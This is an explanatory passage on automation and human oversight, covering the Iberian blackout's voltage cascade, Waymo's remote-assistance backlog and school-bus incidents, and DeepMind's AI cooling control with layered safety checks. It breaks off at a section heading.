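A plant's owner cannot discover this danger by examining that plant alone. For example, five plants might be set to disconnect at 436, 437, 438, 439 and 440 kV. When the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first plant disconnects. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.5 kV, the voltage settles at 436.5 kV and the other four plants stay connected. If each raises it by 1.5 kV, all five disconnect. The settings are the same in both cases, but the grid reacts more strongly to losing a plant in the second. The strength of that reaction depends on the other plants, the lines and the time of day.

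Rooftop solar added to the uncertainty. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that small systems tripped as the grid voltage rose. Grid operators could not monitor most of these systems individually or control them. Many inverters wait three to five minutes after a disturbance before they reconnect, so the oscillations may have caused generation to drop off local networks and then return while operators were trying to steady the voltage.

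### Load shedding

When a grid has too little generation for its demand, its frequency drops below the normal 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. If the frequency drops far enough, more generators disconnect to avoid damage. To prevent this, load shedding automatically disconnects customers until supply and demand balance again.

In Spain, automatic load shedding first disconnects hydroelectric stations that are pumping water uphill, at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz. On 28 April this removed 2,037 MW of demand. Six further steps then disconnect other customers, from 49.0 down to 48.0 Hz. The frequency fell through all six in less than a second and a half. The panel found that the load shedding system had worked as its designers intended. They had designed it for a shortage of generation, which Spain had by then, but excessive voltage was causing the shortage.

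Disconnecting customers can help the frequency but make an overvoltage worse, for two reasons. Many loads contain motors, whose coils absorb reactive power, and disconnecting them ends that absorption. Disconnection also reduces the current in the lines that served those customers. In the earlier example, halving a line's current changed it from absorbing 40 units of reactive power to adding 35.

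The Government of Spain's committee thought load shedding had probably added to the surge in this way. Bialek agrees that it made the overvoltage worse, but says the later investigation found that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout. The timing supports him. The first pumps disconnected at about 12:33:20.2, two seconds after the voltage had passed the limits that plants had to withstand, so load shedding cannot have started the cascade, though it may have sped up the last few seconds.

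Rooftop solar can invalidate another assumption behind load shedding, that disconnecting a local network always reduces a power shortage. Suppose the customers on a feeder, a line that supplies a neighbourhood, use 10 MW. With no solar power, disconnecting the feeder reduces the shortage by 10 MW. If their roofs are producing 6 MW, disconnecting it reduces the shortage by only 4 MW. If they are producing 13 MW, the feeder is sending 3 MW to the rest of the grid, and disconnecting it makes the shortage 3 MW worse. But if the panels have just tripped on overvoltage, the feeder is drawing its full 10 MW again. Whether disconnecting the feeder helps can therefore change within seconds, and a relay that responds only to frequency cannot take this into account.

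The direct-current link to France had a similar problem. Its constant-power setting had helped to calm the oscillations, but it also kept the link exporting while Spain was short of power. The committee estimated that the link's usual setting, which makes it behave more like an ordinary line, could have given Spain up to 3,000 MW more support. The committee doubted that this would have stopped the collapse, since the voltage would still have been too high.

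### Reasonable rules with a bad combined effect

Most of the rules and procedures that contributed to the blackout had a sensible purpose.

| Rule or procedure | Purpose | Effect on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect reactors when the voltage is low | Raise the voltage | Fewer reactors were on when it rose |
| Cut exports and connect more lines during oscillations | Steady the grid | Lines carried less current, which raised the voltage |
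| Keep renewable plants' reactive power in proportion to output | Make absorption predictable | Absorption fell whenever output did |
| Disconnect a plant when its voltage is too high | Protect equipment | The voltage rose for the remaining plants |
| Disconnect customers when the frequency is low | Restore the balance of supply and demand | Lines carried even less current |

Home automation can fail in the same way, as when one rule opens the windows and another turns on the heating. On the grid, though, engineers knew the physics that connected the rules well. The Spanish operator had left some lines disconnected that morning because connecting too many at low demand raises the voltage. When the oscillations came, it reconnected lines and accepted the higher voltage because the oscillations were a more immediate danger.

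The mixture of manual and automatic action made this trade-off riskier. Over about half an hour, people made the changes that raised the voltage, and people would have had to reverse them. The protection that responded to the higher voltage was automatic. An operator could reasonably plan to correct the voltage once the oscillations had stopped, but the plan would work only if the correction came before the protection acted.

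### Who should have controlled the voltage

In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica puts most of the blame on the power plants. It argues that its reactors worked correctly, but that fixed equipment cannot make up for generators that fail to provide dynamic voltage control. It also says that some plants disconnected while the voltage was still within the permitted range.

The first part of this argument is persuasive, because a reactor that helps at one moment can do harm a few minutes later. Operators disconnected one at the Morata substation at 12:24 and reconnected it at 12:28. A generator that follows the voltage would have adjusted automatically in both directions.

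The evidence also shows that generators underperformed. The panel found that several conventional plants had met their required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The government committee found some producing reactive power when they should have been absorbing it. However, the rules did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and a plant that fell short faced no financial penalty.

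Red Eléctrica says that it planned the day's voltage control on the assumption that every plant would meet its obligations. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel found that plants in the Spanish system had also fallen short of their obligations before 28 April. This weakens Red Eléctrica's defence, because the operator was relying on a design-time assumption that earlier experience had already contradicted.

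The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, who heads their association, said Red Eléctrica had run the grid with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and had not corrected a weakness in voltage control despite several earlier warnings (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). Red Eléctrica replied to the panel's report that it "did not fail".

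Both sides have money and reputation at stake, and the panel's task did not include deciding who was liable. In April 2026, Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, opened investigations into Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches and into the large generating companies for alleged "serious" ones. Bialek reported in August that the results were not yet known.

The role of renewable energy is less disputed. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. That is fair to the technology, since solar and wind plants in Portugal already helped control voltage. But Spain had added a lot of renewable generation while keeping a rule that prevented those plants from doing the same.

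### What the panel recommended and what Spain has changed

The panel recommended that grid operators connect shunt reactors automatically, according to Power Magazine. Enlit reports that the panel recommended only studying the matter in detail and considering a common European approach where appropriate. The panel also wanted generators to respond to the actual voltage wherever possible, and Spain to keep to the European limit of 420 kV.

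On protection, it asked grid operators to check that plants' settings match the requirements, including settings on shared transformers such as the one near Granada, and to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. Investigating a plant that disconnects too early on an ordinary day can reveal a fault before it contributes to something worse. Faults can otherwise be missed, as at the Salem nuclear plant, where a failed automatic shutdown went unnoticed because operators had acted quickly.

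For load shedding, the panel recommended equipment that recognises local generation, for example by using "reverse-power blocking", which keeps a feeder connected if it is sending power to the grid. The panel also wanted defence plans that respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency. Its recommendations are voluntary.

Spain has moved furthest on voltage control by renewable plants. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica authorised the first plants to control voltage dynamically, in a service due to start on 1 January (Red Eléctrica, 2025). According to Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, it had authorised 15 gigawatts by 30 October 2026, more than 46% of the 32.5 gigawatts that could take part. About 5 gigawatts had been added in the previous three months. An authorised plant may still fail to respond correctly, as the conventional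 generators had. A royal decree of November 2025 therefore strengthened the CNMC's supervision and required a public report every quarter, according to *El Gobierno aprueba un Real Decreto* (2025), from Spain's energy ministry, MITECO.

In July 2025 the government also approved 65 projects to improve voltage control and stability, including new and refurbished reactors, according to MITECO's *El Gobierno aumenta la resiliencia de la red de transporte* (2025). A further change to the grid plan, also from MITECO, adds 20 reactors, four electronic compensators and eight magnetically controlled reactors, which allow more precise adjustment than ordinary reactors. This partly answers Red Eléctrica's objection that reactors can only switch on or off.

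It is less clear how far Spain has automated the reactors it already had. Red Eléctrica said in March 2026 that many of the panel's recommendations were in place or under way. New reactors that an operator must still switch on would add capacity but would not solve the problem of the last minute before the cascade.

### What automatic reactors would have to assume

Switching reactors automatically requires a voltage trigger, and the obvious settings might have failed on 28 April. A relay set to Spain's 435 kV limit would have acted after the first plants had disconnected. One set to 420 kV would have acted in time at Olmedilla, but at Granada the grid was at only 418 kV just before the transformer tripped. A lower setting would connect reactors on many ordinary days, when they might not be needed.

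A relay that connected reactors every time the voltage rose quickly would have done so in the middle of the 12:03 oscillation, which was already making the voltage drop too low. During that oscillation, the voltage in Extremadura rose by about 32 kV in under a second, much faster than it did at 12:32.

A short delay would help to tell an oscillation from a sustained rise in voltage. In an oscillation with a five-second cycle, the voltage normally spends about two and a half seconds above its average and the same time below it. A relay that acts only after ten seconds of continuously high voltage would ignore such swings and still use less than a fifth of the 57 seconds before the first large loss. Implanted defibrillators have a similar delay, which lets some dangerous rhythms end by themselves. The relay's delay would work only if the next dangerous rise lasted long enough for the relay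 to act. In the final stage of the blackout, the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for just 16 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report. The European method for classifying grid incidents counts a high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so by that measure Spain had no overvoltage violation.

Several automatic reactors can also interfere with one another. Suppose five of them measure 424 kV, and each would lower the voltage by 8 kV. One would be enough, but if all five connect at once, the voltage drops to 384 kV. If they are set to disconnect below 390 kV, they all do so, and the voltage returns to 424 kV. Engineers can prevent this by giving each reactor a different delay, but with ten seconds between them, the fifth would connect only after 50 seconds. Engineers would also have to account for tap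 changers and for thousands of solar and wind plants that now respond to the same voltage.

Operators would still need a way to block automatic switching, for instance to keep a reactor off during an oscillation. They could forget to remove the block, a familiar problem in chemical plants, where staff bypass protection for a good reason and leave the bypass in place. On 28 April, operators went from disconnecting reactors to connecting them within two minutes. Operators would not have to remember to remove a block that expired after a few minutes, but it could expire before the oscillation ended.

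## Robotaxis that ask a remote worker before proceeding

Spain's grid operators had about a minute before rising voltage began to disconnect power plants, but a driverless taxi at a broken traffic light can stop and ask a remote worker. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has its cars do this. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars sent more questions than Waymo's staff could answer promptly, and some sat in intersections while they waited. Three weeks later in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, asked a worker about it, received the wrong answer and drove past the bus.

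### How a car asks

Remote assistance is advice that a distant worker gives a driverless vehicle when the vehicle requests it. It differs from remote driving, in which the worker steers and brakes. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote assistance. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the company's procedure in reply.

When a robotaxi's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote workers, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free worker with the right certification. The worker has not been watching that car and first sees the scene through its cameras. The worker may answer a simple question, such as whether anyone is still in the car, or provide a path around an obstacle, and then returns to the pool. The exchange takes seconds on average,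 including transmission time in both directions.

Waymo says its software keeps control of the driving while a question is open and makes the final decision, so it can reject the worker's advice. McNamara describes a car that delayed taking a worker's suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it. He also says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before a worker replies.

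On that description, the worker is only an adviser. In practice, the worker's role depends on what the car does before the reply comes. If the car carries on, a slow reply doesn't delay it, but if it waits at the intersection until someone answers, the arrangement works as confirmation even if the company calls it advice.

Other companies divide the work differently. May Mobility's remote workers can approve choices that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, which is close to confirmation. Tesla's workers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe when nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Specially trained Waymo workers can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour onto the shoulder of a fast road, but as of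 February 2026 none had done so outside training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the remote assistance workers are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. A more senior team, based only in the United States, deals with collisions and the police.

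So few people can support so many cars because each question is short and the cars normally ask at different times. Waymo sets staffing based on request rates by city and time of day, and on forecasts of trips and mileage. This works as long as the cars' questions are mostly unrelated, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars in the same city the same reason to ask.

### The San Francisco power cut

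The power cut began with a fire at an electrical substation and affected about a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. They may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. It also says that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the slow replies added to congestion on some streets.

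Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had handled the early stages of the power cut, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the cut continued into the evening, more cars reached dark traffic signals and asked remote workers for confirmation. Replies took longer than usual, and some cars waited in place for them. Waymo had also relied on the power company's estimates of when power would return, which were too optimistic.

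The 2026 filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* gives the main figures and the fire department's records of three obstructions.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car on the way, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
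| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, nearly two per car. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. The other 4% is about 64 stoppages, which is consistent with the count of at least 63 manual retrievals reported by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

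The 96% figure does not reflect how long each car was stopped, so it is less reassuring than it looks. A fifty-minute stop counts the same as a three-minute stop if the car eventually drove away. Waymo treats the durations and locations as confidential, so the city cannot tell how many of the stopped cars were near a fire station or on a bus route.

### What the backlog does and does not explain

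The power cut would have strained the emergency services without any robotaxis. Dispatchers took 3,978 emergency calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. The fire department received 58% more calls than usual over 24 hours, some from people stuck in lifts. Human drivers also had to get through the dark intersections, and police directed traffic at some of them. SFMTA says it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

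Some of the stoppages probably had little to do with unanswered questions either. A car can sit for two minutes in an ordinary traffic jam or behind another robotaxi. The car at the substation was in the way by 2:20 p.m., when the fleet was still coping, according to Jain.

The delays to the emergency services also involved two other queues, one on Waymo's hotline for police and fire crews and one for the field teams that collect stranded cars. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, including one call of 53 minutes. City staff first called about the car blocking the ambulance at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would arrive. A faster answer from a remote worker might have prevented that obstruction, but once the car was blocking the ambulance, the crew needed somebody to move it.

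The hotline had already failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The records probably undercount the disruption, because transport staff described further cases aloud but were too busy to write them down.

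### How a queue grows

Apart from the 70 workers, the numbers in this example are invented. If each worker takes 30 seconds per question, 70 workers can answer 140 questions a minute. Suppose the fleet's cars reach dark signals 300 times a minute. If 10% of the cars ask, the workers receive 30 questions a minute, well within their capacity. If 60% ask, they receive 180, and the number of waiting cars grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits 400 ÷ 140, or about 2.9 minutes, before a worker takes its question.

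| Share of cars that ask | Questions a minute | Growth in waiting cars | Wait for a new question after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | None | None |
| 40% | 120 | None | None |
| 50% | 150 | 10 a minute | 43 seconds |
| 60% | 180 | 40 a minute | 2 minutes 51 seconds |

Nobody waits at 40%, but a small increase, to just under 47%, brings the workers to their limit. Beyond that point, the delay depends on how long the overload lasts, so a two-minute test would show little wrong.

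In the earlier inequality, D, the average downside of asking, was fixed for each question. Here it rises with the number of other cars asking. A question that is worth a few seconds' delay on an ordinary evening may not be worth a three-minute wait in the middle of an intersection, even though the car and the signal are the same.

The example assumes that questions arrive evenly, that every worker is free and qualified to answer them, and that each answer takes exactly 30 seconds. Real questions arrive in bursts, so some cars would wait even at 45%. The example also leaves out cars that resolve their own question while waiting, which would shorten the queue, and cars that ask twice, which would lengthen it. Waiting cars also don't reach new signals, so if 400 of the 829 cars in the area were waiting, new questions would arrive more slowly.

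San Francisco's numbers were much smaller than those in the example. If most of the 7,000 crossings took place in the four hours or so before Waymo suspended its service, the fleet crossed about 29 dark signals a minute. Seventy workers taking 30 seconds per question could have kept up even if every car had asked. They would have fallen behind if each question had taken more than 2.4 minutes, or if fewer than 15 of them had been available to answer such questions.

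The backlog therefore probably had causes besides the number of dark signals. The same workers also serve other cities, and Waymo may have had fewer than 70 on duty that Saturday. Cars stuck in the congestion may have sent other kinds of questions, or the same question repeatedly. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests may also work badly when overloaded, which could make delays grow far longer than a shortage of workers alone would. Smith was speculating, and Waymo has not published the request counts or answering times that would settle the question.

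Smith also noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Answering questions in the order they arrive works poorly in that case, because if the car at the front of a line asked last, workers may clear several cars that cannot move before they reach the one blocking them. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, which could help if it puts the car causing the blockage first.

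### Telling the whole fleet at once

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask remote workers less often. It now sends all its cars information about regional power cuts. Jain said that a car that then reaches a dark traffic light doesn't "even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

This is a sensible change for a power cut. On an ordinary day, a single dark signal is unusual, and the car's cameras may have misread it. When the car has information that the whole district has lost power, a dark signal is expected, so the chance that the car is wrong (p) falls. A worker looking at the same video probably adds little. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It kept the rule as its fleet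 grew, until there were so many cars that the rule itself caused problems.

One message to the fleet replaces thousands of separate questions, but if the message is wrong, every car that receives it has the same wrong information. Waymo also has to notice the power cut and get its boundaries roughly right. The remedy covers only an event that someone at Waymo has identified, and an earthquake could block roads, damage signals and knock out phone networks at once. If the network fails, the cars receive neither the message nor a worker's answer. McNamara says they can then drive on and find a place to pull over, but this would be harder if hundreds of cars were doing it at the same time.

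The other remedies are to add workers or remove cars. In the example, 20 more workers would be enough to answer 180 questions a minute, and removing 22% of the cars would have the same effect. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. A company has to do this early, because a car leaving service still has to reach a depot or a parking space. On 20 December, Waymo did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Many reports of stopped cars came in after it had suspended the service.

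### The wrong answer in Austin

In Austin, a remote worker gave a robotaxi the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with no central divider, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

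An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver went by. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Another driver followed it. Nobody was hurt.

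Without the worker's answer, the car might have stayed where it was, as it should have. Waiting would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while wrongly going ahead could have killed a child. Asking was therefore of little use unless the answer was extremely reliable, and people make many mistakes when they check a machine's proposals, as the experiments with airline pilots and others found.

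The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No". The four drivers who had already ignored the stop arms may have made it look as though the signals were off. The question also covered two things, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so doubt about either could lead to a "No". Waymo measures its workers' performance by correctness and handling time, which might encourage quick answers, though nothing published so far connects that with this case.

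The car's ability to reject bad advice did not help. That protection works best when the car has independent evidence, such as when it detects a cyclist in the path a worker has suggested. But a car asks whether a bus's signals are active because it cannot tell, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. A safer design could keep the car stopped as soon as one worker answers "Yes". After a "No", it could require a second worker to agree, or have the car wait until the bus moves or folds in its stop arms.

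### School buses without a wrong answer

Waymo cars had already been passing school buses through no fault of a remote worker. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, traces the problem to a rule meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A car would stop for a school bus, determine that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way.

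The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior in August 2025. The software then sometimes treated a car as blocking a bus when the bus had stopped to load children. As with home automation rules, each part had a sensible purpose, but changing one made another go wrong. Police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and recalled the software in December.

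The incidents continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

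It is unclear how many of the later incidents involved a worker's wrong answer and how many involved only the software. This matters for the remedy, because better training for workers would not correct a faulty rule, and new software would not necessarily catch a wrong "No". Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to have recorded the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras to record violations, while in Atlanta the reports depend on people who happen to see a car pass.

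The NTSB's account of the January incident is still preliminary and gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The report's recommendations will not be binding. Koopman also asks when a company should stop operating while it looks for a solution. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

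### Pulling over with a person under the car

A robotaxi can also do serious harm by moving without asking a remote worker first. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

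Pulling over after a minor collision is usually good practice, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But the rule is safe only if the software has correctly identified the kind of collision and nobody is under the car. Once the Cruise car had stopped, there was enough time to ask a remote worker. Waiting a minute would have blocked a lane, which is trivial compared with the injury. A prompt would not have guaranteed the right decision, because the worker would also have needed a view that showed the pedestrian.

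Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars, too, will pull over after detecting a collision "with or without" a worker's confirmation. The letter does not explain how a car checks for a person underneath it. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. It stopped in its lane instead of pulling over straight away, and a worker called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries and was able to walk to the side of the road.

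What a car should do while it waits for an answer therefore depends on the situation. It should stay still if it is beside a loading school bus or may have a person underneath it. But a designer cannot make "stop and wait" the safe response to every unanswered question, because a car in front of an ambulance should get out of the way.

### Criticism from the city and the Senate

San Francisco's officials object mainly to doing Waymo's work for it. At the March hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said that its crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. When a car is in the way at an emergency, firefighters have to take time from the response to deal with it. They first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's microphone and speaker. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter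 can drive it.

Waymo apologised for the disruption and accepted that first responders should not have to move its cars. It declined to tell city legislators how many remote workers it had for each car or when it would have more capacity. SFMTA wants state regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises with the city to test them. This is more useful than demanding a fixed number of workers, because the number needed depends on how often cars send requests and how long each answer takes.

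*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises the wider industry. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Only Waymo had workers overseas, who hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Markey's office also argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

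Its point about Austin is right, but the worries about distance are less convincing. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and a worker in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds for a worker abroad. The extra tenth of a second would matter a lot to someone steering remotely, but it hardly affects an answer that takes several seconds. The worker who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car passed. Unfamiliarity with American road rules could still cause other mistakes, though Waymo says it trains overseas workers in those rules.

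Waymo says the number of requests is not material because the cars resolve most of them alone. But the figure is essential for judging whether 70 people are enough, though it may not matter for judging how well the cars drive. Regulators would need to know how many requests go unresolved, how long the answers take, and how both change when many cars send requests at once.

### The rules in late 2026

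California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, updated its regulations on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Police can cite a company for its cars' moving violations, and local emergency officials can electronically order cars out of an area. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the rules set licensing and training standards for remote assistants and require companies to report immobilised vehicles.

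The 30-second limit addresses the hotline's failure in December, but it applies only to calls from people, not to requests from cars. A company could therefore answer every firefighter promptly and still leave its cars waiting at intersections.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), a further state law, which came in the autumn, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. It also requires stronger operator support from 2028. Thirty minutes is a long delay when a building is on fire. Of the fire department's three recorded cases from 20 December, only the ambulance's 40-minute delay clearly exceeded that limit.

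In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after incidents in which its cars drove through construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). At the end of the month, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned cars that had entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand.

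The hand-signal fault matters for Waymo's remedy for power cuts because police officers may direct traffic when the lights fail, as they did in San Francisco. A car that has information about the power cut and no longer asks for confirmation has to detect the officer and interpret the signal without help. A worker checking the intersection might have seen an officer the software missed.

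## AI control of cooling systems and industrial plants

A data centre's cooling system can usually wait a few minutes for operators to approve each change, whereas a robotaxi in an intersection needs an answer from its remote worker within seconds. In 2016, an AI system at Google recommended cooling settings and operators carried them out. By 2018 the system was changing the settings itself, because the operators had found it too much work to carry out the recommendations.

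### From recommendations to direct control at Google

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers must remove. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first system, which Google built with the AI laboratory DeepMind. They trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how much energy a building would use for each unit of energy its computers used. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits.

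In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the site's total overhead, meaning all the energy that does not go to the computers, by 15%. If the computers use 100 units and the whole building uses 112, the overhead is 12 units. A 15% cut then saves 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the building's total, which is still a lot of electricity for a company with many data centres.

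*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains why Google stopped relying on operators to make the changes. The operators had learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling over more machines, but said that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The later system chooses new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator needed two minutes to check and enter each set, the work would take 9.6 hours a day. Each confirmation would fit within the time budget, but the friction (D in the earlier inequality) would be far too high.

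Under direct control, the AI system estimates its confidence that each possible action is good and drops those with low confidence. It then checks the rest against limits set by the data centre's operators. It sends the best remaining action from Google's cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary rules take over without a sudden jump in settings.

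Checking twice protects against a fault in either the cloud software or the connection. It does not help if both checks use the same wrong limit, just as a second circuit breaker did not help at the Salem nuclear plant because it was as poorly maintained as the first.

Gamble and Gao report that energy savings grew from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. Google had kept the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for reliability. The savings are relative to the data centres' own past performance, so they may include the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime.

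### A fairer test in two commercial sites

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues made a better comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions work from the results of earlier ones. The researchers adapted Google's method for a university campus and for a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI and the ordinary rule-based controller alternated days for three months. They left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand.

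The AI used 9% less energy than the rules on the campus and 13% less in the complex, and it kept within comfort and equipment limits about as often. The building-systems company Trane had tuned its rules before the test, so savings at an average site might be larger. But the AI saved less in hot weather, when the machines were close to full capacity and it had little choice in how to run them, so savings might be smaller in a hotter climate.

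The researchers' method shows in more detail how an AI can check its own proposals. Every five minutes it generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings that obey fixed limits on the settings themselves. For each one, a group of neural networks predicts the energy use and 24 readings, such as water temperatures and flows. The networks learned from the same data but started from different random values, so they tend to disagree where they have little evidence. For a reading with an upper limit, an action survives only if

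predicted reading + α × disagreement ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the limit is 10°C and α is 2. An action with a predicted temperature of 9.0°C and a disagreement of 0.3 scores 9.6 and passes. One with a prediction of 8.8°C and a disagreement of 0.8 scores 10.4 and fails, although its predicted temperature is lower. The AI usually takes the surviving action with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tries a less certain one to learn from it. If no action survives, the ordinary rules take over.

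This check requires good predictions. In early versions, the networks' predictions often did not depend on the proposed settings, because the rule-based controller had rarely varied them and the old data showed little of their effect. These predictions still fitted the old data well, but they were the same for every proposal, so the check could not separate good proposals from bad ones. The researchers found the fault by testing whether the networks reproduced relationships that engineers already knew, such as the extra energy that two chillers use when one would be enough.

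Other companies have tried similar systems. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists one at the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and one that took control of a commercial building in northern Europe in 2020. But there is still little public evidence on learned control of commercial cooling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the work by Luo and colleagues as two field experiments, which do not amount to a broad, lasting rollout.

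### Two valves in a Japanese chemical plant

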